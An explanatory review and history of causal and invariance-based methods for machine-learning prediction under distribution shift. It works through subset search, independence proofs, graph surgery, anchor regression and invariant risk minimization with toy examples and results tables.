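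In the pollutant example, with the pollutant as S, P is a town where the symptom is unrelated to the illness. The guarantee is useful only if such towns could plausibly exist. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also studied average error in a similar linear example. If the link from illness to symptom varies randomly around zero, the rule fitted to pooled data is never better on average than the invariant rule. If the link varies around some other value, the invariant rule is sure to do better on average only when the variation is large enough.

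### Searching for the best invariant set

The invariant set is usually unknown, so the researchers search for it. Like invariant causal prediction (ICP), their subset search tests every subset of the inputs and rejects those whose regression errors differ in distribution between the training environments. ICP then keeps only the inputs that all the remaining subsets share, which protects against false causes but discards useful predictors. The subset search instead chooses the remaining subset with the smallest error on held-out data from the training environments. For example, if all the environments are identical, ICP can only predict the average label, while the subset search uses all the inputs.

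The three towns from the previous section show the benefit and the danger of the subset search. With data from town A and from town C, where a drug reverses the symptom, ICP selects no variables, and predicting the average gives an error of 2. The subset search selects the pollutant, which lowers the error to 1.

Towns A and B differ only in how much exposure to the pollutant varies. With data from these towns, the search selects both the pollutant and the symptom, with weights of 0.5 each, because this halves the error. In town C this rule has an error of 3.5, which is worse than guessing the average. The researchers point out that the search can exclude an input only if its relation to the label changed across the training data. They suggest that a cautious user could look at the predictions of all the subsets that passed.

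In simulations with three causes and three other inputs, the search reliably found an invariant set once it had more than four training environments. With more than five, it did as well as a regression on the true causes. The search took 0.07 seconds with six inputs and 1.6 seconds with ten, but was infeasible with 30. A greedy version, which adds or removes one input at a time, took about 1.2 seconds with 30 inputs but is not guaranteed to find the best set.

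The researchers also used the yeast data on which Peters and colleagues had tested ICP. They predicted the activity of a target gene from that of ten others, in a strain that lacked one of the ten. The missing gene was a cause of the target gene in 39 problems, and was strongly correlated with it but not a cause in 269. Pooled regression did well on the 39 causal problems but made more severe mistakes on the others, where predicting the average worked comparatively well. The subset search did reasonably well on both sets.

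The paper reports these errors only as box plots without outliers, so the size of the gain is unclear. The 269 problems were also unusually hard for pooled regression because they were chosen for their strong correlations. On a standard school dataset, the search performed about the same as pooling, perhaps because the schools differed too little.

With some labels from the new environment, researchers can test invariance there and also use the inputs outside the invariant set. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treat those inputs as missing in the training environments and fit one Gaussian model to all the data. In simulations, this usually predicted better than a regression on the new environment's data alone, and was otherwise only slightly worse. They offer no guarantee for this method.

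### Proving that a set of inputs transfers

Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues pointed out in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (2017) that a set of inputs can be invariant in all the training environments and still fail in the target environment. Their method also uses data from the target environment, but it needs only the inputs, not the labels.

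Magliacane et al. (2018) add *context variables* to the causal graph to describe the setting in which the data were collected. One of them, C₁, is 0 in the source environments and 1 in the target. The method assumes that the measured system does not affect the context and that no hidden factor affects both. It looks for a set of inputs given which the label is independent of C₁, so that the label's distribution given those inputs is the same in source and target. This independence can't be tested directly because the target has no labels, but it may follow from other independences that the data do reveal.

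We can tell their small example with the pollutant. The source is a town where people live at different distances from a factory, and distance is the second context variable. The target is a town with a new drug. Suppose the source data show three things:

- Distance from the factory is related to the illness.
- Among people with the same exposure to the pollutant, distance and illness are unrelated.
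- Among people who are equally ill, distance and the symptom are unrelated.

The first two facts imply that distance affects exposure and exposure affects the illness. If the illness affected exposure instead, or a hidden factor affected both, comparing people with equal exposure would create a relation between distance and illness. The third fact shows that the symptom does not cause the illness. If it did, distance and the symptom would still be related among equally ill people.

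Now assume that the drug does not act directly on the illness. It could then affect the illness only by changing exposure, so the illness has the same distribution given exposure in both towns. Exposure alone is therefore a safe predictor, and we learned this without drawing the graph or seeing a diagnosis from the target. The subset search would have chosen exposure and the symptom together, because their joint relation to the illness is the same at every distance in the source. If the drug changes the symptom, this choice can produce arbitrarily large errors.

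Magliacane and colleagues divide the gap between a rule's predictions and the best possible ones into two parts. *Transfer bias* comes from using a relation that has changed, and *incomplete information bias* comes from leaving out inputs. In town C, the best rule has weights of 0.5 on the pollutant and −0.5 on the symptom, with an error of 0.5. The rule learned in towns A and B adds 3 to this error through transfer bias, and the rule that uses only the pollutant adds 0.5 through incomplete information bias. If the drug had barely changed the symptom, leaving the symptom out would have added more error than using the rule from towns A and B.

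The algorithm ranks all subsets of the inputs by their error in the source data. Starting with the best, it uses an automated theorem prover to check whether the independences in the data imply that the subset transfers. It predicts from the first subset with a proof, and makes no prediction if no subset has one.

Besides faithfulness, the proof assumes that every independence involving the label in the source also holds in the target, and that the change of context does not directly affect the label. Data can occasionally support the last assumption. For example, if the illness has a second symptom whose distribution given exposure is the same in both towns, the drug probably does not affect the illness directly.

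The researchers compared their method with one that uses random forests to choose the inputs with the lowest source error. They simulated 200 three-variable systems, and their method gave an answer for 121. It had lower errors than the baseline when the change of context had large effects, and higher errors when source and target were almost the same. They also made 1,000 small prediction problems from blood measurements of 441 ordinary mice and about ten mice with each of 13 gene deletions. The method abstained in 170 of these and did about as well as the baseline in the rest. Ten mice per deletion is very little data for independence tests, so this is a weak test of the idea. The method could also handle only about seven variables on a laptop.

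### Graph surgery

Sometimes no useful set of inputs is invariant. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) gives an example in which doctors want to diagnose lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking causes lung cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease, but the records don't include smoking. The researchers draw this as a selection diagram, with a marker on aspirin because hospitals differ in how they prescribe it.

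Aspirin use is evidence that a patient smokes, but the strength of that evidence varies by hospital. Ignoring aspirin doesn't solve the problem, because what chest pain indicates also depends on who takes aspirin. The only invariant set of inputs is the empty set, so a method that selects inputs would predict the same risk for every patient.

*Graph surgery* instead predicts as if someone had assigned aspirin without regard to smoking:

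P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Neither factor on the right depends on how doctors prescribe aspirin, and both can be estimated from one hospital's records.

The following numbers for the example are invented. Half the patients smoke. Lung cancer affects 18 percent of smokers and 2 percent of non-smokers, or 10 percent of all patients. Chest pain occurs in 80 percent of patients with cancer who don't take aspirin and 60 percent of those who do. Among patients without cancer, the figures are 20 percent and 5 percent. The first hospital gives aspirin to 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers, and the second does the reverse. All the models are trained on data from the first hospital.

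| Probability of cancer in a patient with chest pain | On aspirin | Not on aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting invariant inputs | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 70% | 13% |
| Graph surgery | 57% | 31% |
| Truth in the first hospital | 70% | 13% |
| Truth in the second hospital | 31% | 44% |

Graph surgery gives the same predictions in every hospital, but they are exactly right only where aspirin use is unrelated to smoking. The method is less accurate than the ordinary model in the first hospital and more accurate in the second.

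To find such a rule for a given diagram, the algorithm intervenes on every variable with a marker and tries conditioning on each subset of the others. An existing procedure determines which of the resulting distributions can be computed from the training data, and the algorithm chooses the one of these with the lowest held-out error. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a stable rule of this kind whenever one exists, and that it succeeds whenever selecting inputs does and in some other cases. Their proof that the rule has the smallest worst-case error applies only to certain diagrams, which do not include the aspirin example.

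The method works even if the label has a marker, as under label shift. In that case, it drops P(cancer) and keeps only P(pain | cancer, aspirin). A patient with chest pain and no aspirin would get a score of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80 percent, as if half of all patients had cancer. Such a score can help rank patients but would badly overstate their risk.

The researchers simulated the aspirin example with linear equations. They trained ordinary regression and the subset search on data from ten environments, and graph surgery on data from one. They repeated the simulation 500 times and tested each run in 100 new environments. Only graph surgery was consistently stable, though ordinary regression did best in environments close to the training ones. The subset search should have selected the empty set, but it selected all the inputs in 70 percent of runs. Graph surgery had a great advantage because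 the researchers gave it the true diagram.

### Anchor regression

The first three methods protect against changes of any size. Anchor regression, by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, lets the user decide how large a change to prepare for. It needs an *anchor*, a variable A that nothing else in the system affects, such as the season or the batch in which a laboratory processed a sample. The method chooses the coefficients b that minimize

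E[((1 − P_A)(Y − Xb))²] + γ·E[(P_A(Y − Xb))²].

P_A stands for the part of a quantity that the anchor predicts linearly. If the anchor divides the data into groups, the first term is the error that remains within groups, and the second is the average of the groups' squared mean errors. A larger γ more heavily penalizes rules that predict too high in some groups and too low in others.

At γ = 1, the terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares. At γ = 0, the method ignores differences between groups. As γ grows without limit, the method brings each group's mean error as close to zero as possible. This gives the same result as *instrumental variables*, a method economists use to estimate causal effects despite hidden common causes.

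The researchers give an example that we can tell with exercise X, health Y and unrecorded motivation H. The anchor A is 1 for people who live near a gym and −1 for the rest, in equal numbers:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal effect of exercise is 1, but least squares gives a weight of 1.67 because motivated people both exercise more and are healthier. If a policy now shifts everyone's exercise so that t replaces A, a rule with weight b has the squared error

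(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + t²(1 − b)².

In the training data t² is always 1. The anchor objective is the same expression with γ in place of t², so anchor regression minimizes the worst-case error over all shifts from t = −√γ to t = √γ. The solution is b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ).

| γ | Weight on exercise | Error at t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 28.0 |
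| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| No limit (causal) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The general theorem covers any linear model with hidden variables. It guarantees the smallest worst-case error for shifts up to √γ times as large as those the anchor caused during training, in the same directions. A shift in a direction that the anchor never affected can still cause large errors. The theorem also does not cover changes other than shifts in the average. For example, every variable in the three towns averages zero, so the penalty is always zero and anchor regression equals least squares for any positive γ, even with data from town C.

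Unlike an instrumental variable, the anchor may also act on the label or on hidden factors. When it does, causal coefficients can predict poorly. Suppose A is an advertising campaign that affects motivation (H) instead of directly affecting exercise (X), so that H = A + noise and X = H + noise. If a new campaign raises motivation by 2, the causal weight of 1 has an error of 21, compared with 4.3 for anchor regression at γ = 5. The causal weight protects against changes in exercise but makes little use of exercise as a sign of motivation.

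Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing γ by cross-validation, leaving out whole groups, such as days, and picking the value that gives the lowest error on the worst of them, for example at the 90th percentile. This works only if future environments differ in much the same way as past ones.

Researchers applied anchor regression to gene activity in 13 human tissues. A standard regression explained 37 percent of the variation on average within a tissue, but when applied to another tissue, it did slightly worse than predicting the mean. Anchor regression did not solve this problem. But when the researchers ranked associations by how stable they were as the tuning parameter γ varied, more of the top ones reappeared in other tissues than with the standard method.

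They also predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind. The data covered 17,379 hours, with the day as the anchor. At the 90th percentile of daily errors, anchor regression with γ of about 2 did 10 percent better than least squares. That improvement may be slightly overstated, because they chose γ on the same held-out data.

### A shared test on bicycle rentals

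Subbaswamy and colleagues used the same data to compare three of the methods with least squares. They trained each on three seasons and tested it on the fourth, separately for each year. The table gives the mean squared error for the square root of hourly rentals, with the lowest in bold.

| Test season | Least squares | Anchor regression | Subset search | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | **20.5** | 42.2 | 20.7 |
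| Year 1, season 2 | **23.2** | **23.2** | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | **29.9** |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | **28.2** |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | **32.2** | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | **39.2** | 46.1 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | **46.7** | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | **44.4** |
| Average | 33.9 | **33.5** | 38.3 | 34.7 |

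Anchor regression was never worse than least squares, but its average error was only about 1 percent lower. Graph surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests, but its average error was higher than that of least squares. The researchers observed that graph surgery tended to do best when least squares did badly, and attributed this to its stability. But in the third season of the second year, when least squares did worst, graph surgery had the highest error of any method. The researchers had guessed the causal diagram, placing markers on temperature, humidity and wind, so the failure may be due to the diagram rather than the method. The subset search roughly doubled the error in one season. If the diagram is right, the search could not have succeeded, because no set of the weather variables is invariant.

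In these tests on real data, none of the methods had a much lower average error than ordinary methods. The tests also involved few variables or small samples, so they don't show how the methods would perform on larger problems. The table below compares what each method requires and what it protects against.

| Method | What must be known beforehand | Data from the new environment | Changes it protects against | Results on real data |
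|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset search | Which environment each example came from, and that the chosen set stays invariant | None | Any that preserve the label's distribution given the chosen set | Milder errors than pooling for some yeast genes, no gain for schools, worse than least squares for bicycles |
| Independence proofs | Which variables describe the context, and that the new context does not act directly on the label | Inputs without labels | Any that preserve the independences used in the proof | Similar to the baseline for mice, with no answer in 17% of cases |
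| Graph surgery | The causal diagram, and which mechanisms may change | None | Any change to the marked mechanisms | Best in 3 of 8 bicycle tests, slightly worse than least squares on average |
| Anchor regression | An anchor variable, and roughly how large the shifts will be | None | Shifts in directions seen in training, up to √γ times as large | About 1% better than least squares for bicycles on average, 10% better on bad days |

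## The groups and textbooks that carried causal inference into machine learning, 2010–2020

Two researchers who had worked with Bernhard Schölkopf at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, Germany, contributed to three of these four methods: Jonas Peters to the subset search and anchor regression, and Joris Mooij to the independence proofs. Suchi Saria's group at Johns Hopkins University developed the fourth, graph surgery, using selection diagrams from Pearl and Bareinboim at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

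### Tübingen

Schölkopf ends his essay *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) by describing how his group came to the subject. He first heard Pearl speak in 2001 and was fascinated, but was busy with statistical learning theory. In 2004 Dominik Janzing, a friend from his student days who worked on quantum information, was starting a project on causality with a student, and he later asked Schölkopf to help supervise the student's doctorate. Schölkopf consulted Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, who told him to decide "if you want to play this game", a response Schölkopf describes as fairly enthusiastic by Vapnik's standards. Janzing joined the Tübingen lab in 2007. The lab also recruited Peters as a doctoral student, and Mooij and Kun Zhang as postdoctoral researchers.

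Much of the group's early work was about telling cause from effect when only two variables are observed. Around 2009 or 2010, its members began to ask whether causality could also improve machine learning. Schölkopf was thinking of an old story, probably a legend, about a neural network that seemed to recognize tanks but had learned the weather or the time of day in the photographs. He hoped that a classifier built on causal knowledge would avoid this mistake.

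An invitation to lecture at the 2011 Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) forced the group to finish its work on causal and anticausal learning. Schölkopf and Janzing drafted the paper that November during a week in a holiday house in the Black Forest, in a file named "invariant.tex". Schölkopf announced the prediction about unlabeled data in the lecture, before the group had done its meta-analysis of published results. The meta-analysis is somewhat more convincing because the researchers did not fit the prediction to its results.

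Schölkopf believes that the lecture helped bring causality into the mainstream of machine learning. He quotes an email in which Pearl called it "a miracle", but Pearl's enthusiasm doesn't show how many other researchers it persuaded. The paper itself only narrowly got into a leading conference in 2012. Ten years later, the ideas had a much larger audience, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen presented them in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), a paper for the International Congress of Mathematicians.

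### Zurich, Copenhagen and Amsterdam

Peters took the idea of invariance to the statistics seminar at ETH Zurich, where he completed his doctorate. Peter Bühlmann, a full professor there since 2004, works on causal inference and data with very many variables. His methods have uses in biology and medicine, according to the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. Marloes Maathuis, who also studies causality, was on the faculty from 2007 to 2022.

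The move changed the kind of result researchers looked for. The 2012 Tübingen paper proposed a general principle, while invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters developed with Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen, came with a statistical guarantee. Christina Heinze-Deml and Dominik Rothenhäusler, who led the work on nonlinear ICP and anchor regression, were also at ETH.

Two notices from the University of Copenhagen, *Jonas Peters, associate professor in Statistics* and *Jonas Peters, Professor of Statistics*, describe his other training and appointments. Schölkopf, Janzing and Bühlmann supervised his doctorate. He stayed at ETH as a postdoctoral researcher from 2012 to 2015, led the causality group in Tübingen, and moved to Copenhagen in August 2016. He had also worked with Léon Bottou at Microsoft and with Peter Spirtes at Carnegie Mellon University, which connected him to most of the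 groups in this history.

Mooij spent three years in Tübingen, moved to Nijmegen in 2011, and joined the University of Amsterdam in 2013. Research grants there later paid for a group of three doctoral students and three postdoctoral researchers who worked only on causality. Sara Magliacane's paper on domain adaptation, with Mooij as last author, continued the Tübingen group's interest in prediction. Its proofs, however, rely on patterns of independence in the data, an approach that goes back to Carnegie Mellon and UCLA.

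### Carnegie Mellon, UCLA and Johns Hopkins

At Carnegie Mellon, the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour had spent decades developing methods for learning causal graphs from data. Schölkopf met Spirtes in 2009, and Zhang later joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty. Zhang, Glymour and Schölkopf worked with others on the 2016 paper about features that shift and rescale between domains, so the two groups were collaborating on distribution shift by then.

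Bareinboim finished his doctorate under Pearl at UCLA in 2014, then taught at Purdue University and, from 2019, at Columbia. Ilya Shpitser, another of Pearl's students, helped prove that the do-calculus can derive every effect that a causal graph and observational data determine. Shpitser later joined Johns Hopkins, where Saria's group based its graph surgery method on an algorithm that he and Pearl had published in 2006. Saria works on medical prediction, so her group's papers use hospital examples.

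### Microsoft and Facebook

In March 2011 Bottou, then at Microsoft, asked Schölkopf to send him a strong causality student for an internship, and Peters went. Bottou and Peters's 2013 paper with seven colleagues used a search engine's records to estimate how people would have responded to different ad placements. One of the seven, Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela, had edited a book on distribution shift in 2009. Schölkopf credits Peters's internship with helping to start causality research in industry.

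Bottou and David Lopez-Paz both later moved to Facebook's AI research lab. Lopez-Paz's Cambridge doctoral thesis, "From Dependence to Causation" (2016), was about learning causal direction from data. In 2017 the two published a paper with Schölkopf on causal signals in images. Bottou and Lopez-Paz then wrote *Invariant Risk Minimization* with Ishaan Gulrajani and Martin Arjovsky, who was Bottou's doctoral student at New York University.

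Arjovsky and colleagues thank Peters and Heinze-Deml for their help, though the acknowledgment doesn't show what either contributed. The text gives better evidence of a debt to Zurich, because the researchers say they follow ICP in treating the data as coming from several environments. Two fictional students in the paper also recall a lecture by Schölkopf, and one of them disagrees with it.

### Workshops and challenges

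Before 2011, causality was a subject for workshops at the edge of machine-learning conferences. Isabelle Guyon, whom Schölkopf knew from his work on kernel methods, had become interested in causality through the problem of choosing which inputs a model should use. She, Janzing and Schölkopf edited the proceedings of a 2008 NIPS workshop. The following year Schölkopf and Janzing helped organize another at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science meetings, with the statistician Steffen Lauritzen and Guyon's collaborator André Elisseeff. Schölkopf writes that this meeting helped his group become part of the causality community. The group worked out its ideas about invariance partly at a second Dagstuhl workshop, in July 2011.

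Guyon also organized public competitions. In one from 2008, contestants had to predict a variable after the organizers had intervened on some of the others. This resembled the later problem of predicting in a new environment, except that the training data for each task came from a single environment. In 2013 she ran a challenge on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, in which contestants had to judge from measurements of two variables whether one caused the other. A workshop at NIPS that year discussed the results.

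According to Schölkopf, several methods can detect causal direction better than chance. Lopez-Paz and his co-authors treated the problem as classification, training a model on pairs of variables whose causal direction was known. Competitions on this task introduced machine-learning researchers to causal inference in a familiar format, with data, a score and a ranking. But pairs of variables without separate environments can't be used to test whether an invariant predictor works in a new setting.

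### The textbooks

Pearl's *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009) taught researchers in statistics, computer science, philosophy and the health and social sciences how to compute the effects of interventions from a causal graph. Pearl also suggested in the book that methods for finding causes might work best on data collected over time under slightly varying conditions, because accidental patterns would then disappear and structural ones would remain. Schölkopf quotes this remark, which anticipates invariant causal prediction (ICP). The second edition came out two years before the first paper on transportability, so its readers had to learn that theory elsewhere.

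*Causation, Prediction, and Search* (Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, 1993, second edition 2000) was the standard work on learning causal graphs. It shows how patterns of independence among many variables can rule out some causal structures, usually with data from one population. MIT Press published the second edition in its main machine-learning series, 17 years before *Elements of Causal Inference* appeared in the same series. Machine-learning researchers therefore had access to the book long before causality became popular with them, but they lacked a reason to think causality would help with prediction.

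*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela and three colleagues, came from within the field. Its chapters, written for researchers, mainly cover covariate shift and how to correct for it. Amos Storkey's chapter uses graphs to distinguish kinds of shift by which part of the data-generating process has changed. Schölkopf's group later added an argument about which kind to expect.

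*The Book of Why* (2018), by Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, explained causal inference to general readers. It separates three kinds of question: what we can expect when we see something, what will happen if we do something, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. Pearl argues that machine learning had mostly dealt with the first. The last chapter introduces transportability but doesn't teach readers to derive a transport formula.

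*Elements of Causal Inference*, by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), was the book that addressed machine-learning readers most directly. It requires only basic probability and statistics or machine learning. It begins with the two-variable problem, which they call both the most fundamental and the least realistic in the field, and later devotes two chapters to connections with machine learning. They warn that learning causal structure from data is possible only in rather limited situations, and they do not promise that the algorithms will work on a reader's problem. Their acknowledgments confirm how closely the groups were connected. They thank Pearl, Bühlmann, Meinshausen, Maathuis, Lopez-Paz and Rojas-Carulla, and say that Mooij and Zhang took part in much of the research.

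Some evidence suggests that people used the book for teaching. Students in Karlsruhe, Zurich and Tübingen proofread early versions. The publisher offers the book free online, and Peters's page at the University of Copenhagen links to programming exercises and lists the book's 2018 American Statistical Association award for education in causality. Peters also taught a popular course on the subject, according to the University Post article *No coincidence. Causality professor named SCIENCE Teacher of the Year*. None of this shows how many machine-learning researchers learned from the book, but Arjovsky and colleagues cite it as their reference for the tools of causation.

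### Invariance and transportability in "Elements of Causal Inference"

*Elements of Causal Inference* discusses invariance throughout. Near the beginning, it extends the independence of cause and mechanism to systems with any number of variables and traces the idea back to Haavelmo and other economists. It later returns to invariance to explain how to estimate causal effects, find causes and adapt to a new domain.

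Readers can also try invariant causal prediction (ICP) with a short program that simulates two environments in which X1 and X2 cause Y, and Y and X2 cause X3. The true effect of X2 on Y, with X1 held fixed, is 0.6. In a regression on the pooled data, X2 has a weight of 1.38 and all three inputs are highly significant. ICP returns only X1 and X2, and puts the effect of X2 between 0.59 and 0.61.

The section on the do-calculus ends with two sentences on transportability, which describe the problem but not how to solve it. The index has no entry for transportability, and the section on domain adaptation does not mention the theory.

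This is surprising because the book contains most of what a reader would need for it. To work out which relations still hold after an intervention, the book adds a variable to the causal graph for whether the intervention took place, with an arrow into whatever the intervention changes.

The added variable serves the same purpose as a marker in a selection diagram, and the authors credit the construction to Pearl's *Causality*. This variable and the three rules of the do-calculus, which they also state, are enough to derive the formula that adjusts the Los Angeles trial for the ages of New Yorkers.

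For prediction in a new domain, the book instead recommends the subset search. A student who followed this advice could not solve the lung cancer example, which graph surgery can handle, and would not learn how to combine two trials when neither is sufficient alone.

The book's choice of topics is understandable. It says that the selection reflects its authors' taste and that much important work had to be shortened or left out, and two of the authors had helped develop the invariance methods. These methods also suit a reader who has data from several places but no causal diagram. Still, the book made invariance look like something to search for in data, whereas transportability theory derives it from assumptions about what has changed. The book does not claim that linking invariance to domain adaptation had yet brought major improvements.

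### Schölkopf's essay

*Causality for Machine Learning* made the case for causality to readers who might never read a textbook on it. Schölkopf based it on talks he had given at conferences and at laboratories such as DeepMind. He argues that much of machine learning's success has come on problems where the training and test data share a distribution, and that its hardest open problems arise when the two distributions differ.

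One of his examples is an online shop that recommends a laptop to someone looking for a laptop bag. Laptops and bags sell together, and this correlation is symmetric, but people buy the bag because they have the laptop. A recommendation is an intervention, so predicting its effect requires knowing which purchase leads to the other.

The essay extends the principle of independent mechanisms into a hypothesis that small changes in the world usually affect only a few mechanisms at a time. A model with a separate part for each mechanism would then need changes to only a few parts in a new setting. Schölkopf also hypothesizes that tiny, deliberate changes to an input should be less likely to fool a model that predicts effects from causes, and he cites one defense against such attacks in support.

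In his most impressive practical result, his group and astronomers at New York University used data from other stars to estimate and remove the errors that a space telescope added to each star's brightness. Stars light-years apart can't affect one another, so any pattern they share probably comes from the telescope. The method helped to find 36 candidate planets, 21 of which other work confirmed. The result shows that a known causal structure can improve data analysis. It does not depend on invariance across environments, or show that a model can learn a causal structure and carry it to a new setting.

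Transportability again receives only a brief mention, as work that complements the Tübingen group's own, although Schölkopf thanks both Pearl and Bareinboim for discussions. He writes much more about a problem that neither approach had solved. Causal methods normally start with meaningful variables, such as exposure, illness and symptom, but a photograph is a grid of pixels, so a model would first have to learn which combinations of pixels correspond to a cow or to the grass. Arjovsky and colleagues had raised the same objection to ICP a few months earlier and proposed a new method because of it.

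## Invariant risk minimization, 2019

In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) considered the most important drawback of invariant causal prediction (ICP) to be its difficulty with inputs such as pixels. A cow can stand anywhere in a photograph, so no fixed set of pixels has a stable relation to the label "cow", and it is hard to say what a causal graph of pixels would mean. He also objected that the search over subsets is long and that the tests reject every subset if the data fit a causal model only approximately.

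Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that would learn features from raw inputs, without a causal graph or a search over subsets. They called it *invariant risk minimization* (IRM). Bottou (2019) presented the idea in *Learning Representation with Causal Invariance*, a keynote at a large machine-learning conference in May, two months before the IRM paper came out.

### The principle

IRM splits a model into a *representation* Φ, which turns the input into features, and a *classifier* w, which turns the features into a prediction. ("Classifier" is the paper's term even when the label is a number.) The goal is to find a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

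For the usual measures of error, this means the average label given the features, E[Y | Φ(X) = h], is the same in every environment where the feature value h occurs. If Φ measures only how green the background is, the best classifier differs between two countries with different shares of cows on grass. The same classifier could be best in both countries if Φ describes the animal's shape.

Unlike ICP, IRM can accept the pollutant as a predictor even when the noise in illness severity changes between environments, because the average severity at a given exposure stays the same.

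The definition does not mention causes. Arjovsky and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because some laws are invariant even though it is unclear what causes what. In the ideal gas law, for example, pressure, volume and temperature constrain one another, and none of them is obviously the effect.

Invariance alone is not enough, since a representation that ignores the input can also satisfy the definition. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest error:

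minimize Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

Here Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, and w∘Φ is the complete model. The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for a single Φ requires finding the best classifier in each environment. Φ changes at every training step, so this search would have to be repeated each time, which is impractical for a neural network.

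### From the principle to IRMv1

To make the problem manageable, the researchers replaced the constraint with a penalty:

Σ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)],

where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ sets how much invariance counts compared with accuracy.

They began with linear classifiers and squared error, for which least squares gives the best classifier in each environment:

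wᵉ = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY].

The squared distance between w and wᵉ is an obvious penalty, but it can be very large even when the representation is close to invariant. For example, suppose the representation consists of the pollutant X1 and c·X2, where X2 is the symptom, and the classifier gives X1 a weight of 1 and ignores the other feature. At s = 10, where s is the variance of both the pollutant and the noise in the illness, invariance requires c = 0, which removes the symptom. If c is tiny but not zero, least squares compensates by giving the shrunken symptom an enormous weight, which makes the distance enormous too.

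The solution was to multiply through by the matrix E[ΦΦᵀ], which gives the penalty

D = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

This is also zero exactly when w is optimal, but it changes smoothly:

| c | Distance between classifiers | New penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

Starting from c = 1, gradient descent on the distance would move away from the correct value of c, while gradient descent on the new penalty would move towards it.

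The new penalty can be reduced without changing the model's predictions. For example, dividing every feature by 1,000 and multiplying the classifier by 1,000 reduces the penalty by a factor of a million. To prevent this, Arjovsky and colleagues fixed the classifier and trained only the representation. In principle, this does not limit which predictors the model can learn, because the representation can absorb any invertible change to the classifier.

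They also showed that, for linear models, the fixed classifier can be the single number 1.0. A linear predictor with weights v is invariant for some linear representation exactly when

v · ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment,

where ∇Rᵉ(v) is the gradient of the error. In other words, making all the weights slightly larger or smaller by the same factor would not reduce the error in any environment. The representation can therefore output the prediction itself, and the penalty only needs to check whether 1.0 is the best number to multiply it by.

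The last step was to write this check as a derivative, so that it also applies to other measures of error and to neural networks. The result is IRMv1, the practical version of the method:

minimize Σ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·(dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²] over Φ.

At λ = 0, this is ordinary training (ERM). In practice, the derivative is estimated from small random batches of data, and the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average. "Invariant Risk Minimization" avoids this by multiplying the derivatives from two separate batches.

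IRMv1 tests whether rescaling the output would help in some environment, but not whether some other function of the output would, so it checks less than the original principle requires. The paper left open whether non-invariant predictors could pass this weaker test and still have a low error. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) later showed that they can.

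### The penalty on the three-variable example

For a rule that predicts the illness as a·X1 + b·X2, the derivative in the penalty is

2[s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b²].

An invariant rule makes this zero at both s = 10 and s = 20, which is possible only if the expression in parentheses and b² are both zero. So b = 0, and a is either 0 or 1. The only linear rules without a penalty are "always predict zero" and "predict the pollutant level". The second has the lower error, so two environments are enough to find the causal rule.

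ERM on the pooled data gives weights of 1/16 and 15/16, for which the derivative is 0.59 at s = 10 and −0.59 at s = 20. The predictions are slightly too large in the first environment and slightly too small in the second. These errors cancel in the pooled data, so ERM does not correct them.

The next table shows the weights that minimize the IRMv1 objective with unlimited data. The last column gives the error at s = 10 if a drug reverses the symptom.

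| λ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Average training error | Error after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 73.6 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 1.6 | 52.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 9.2 | 16.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 14.2 | 10.5 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 15 | 10 |

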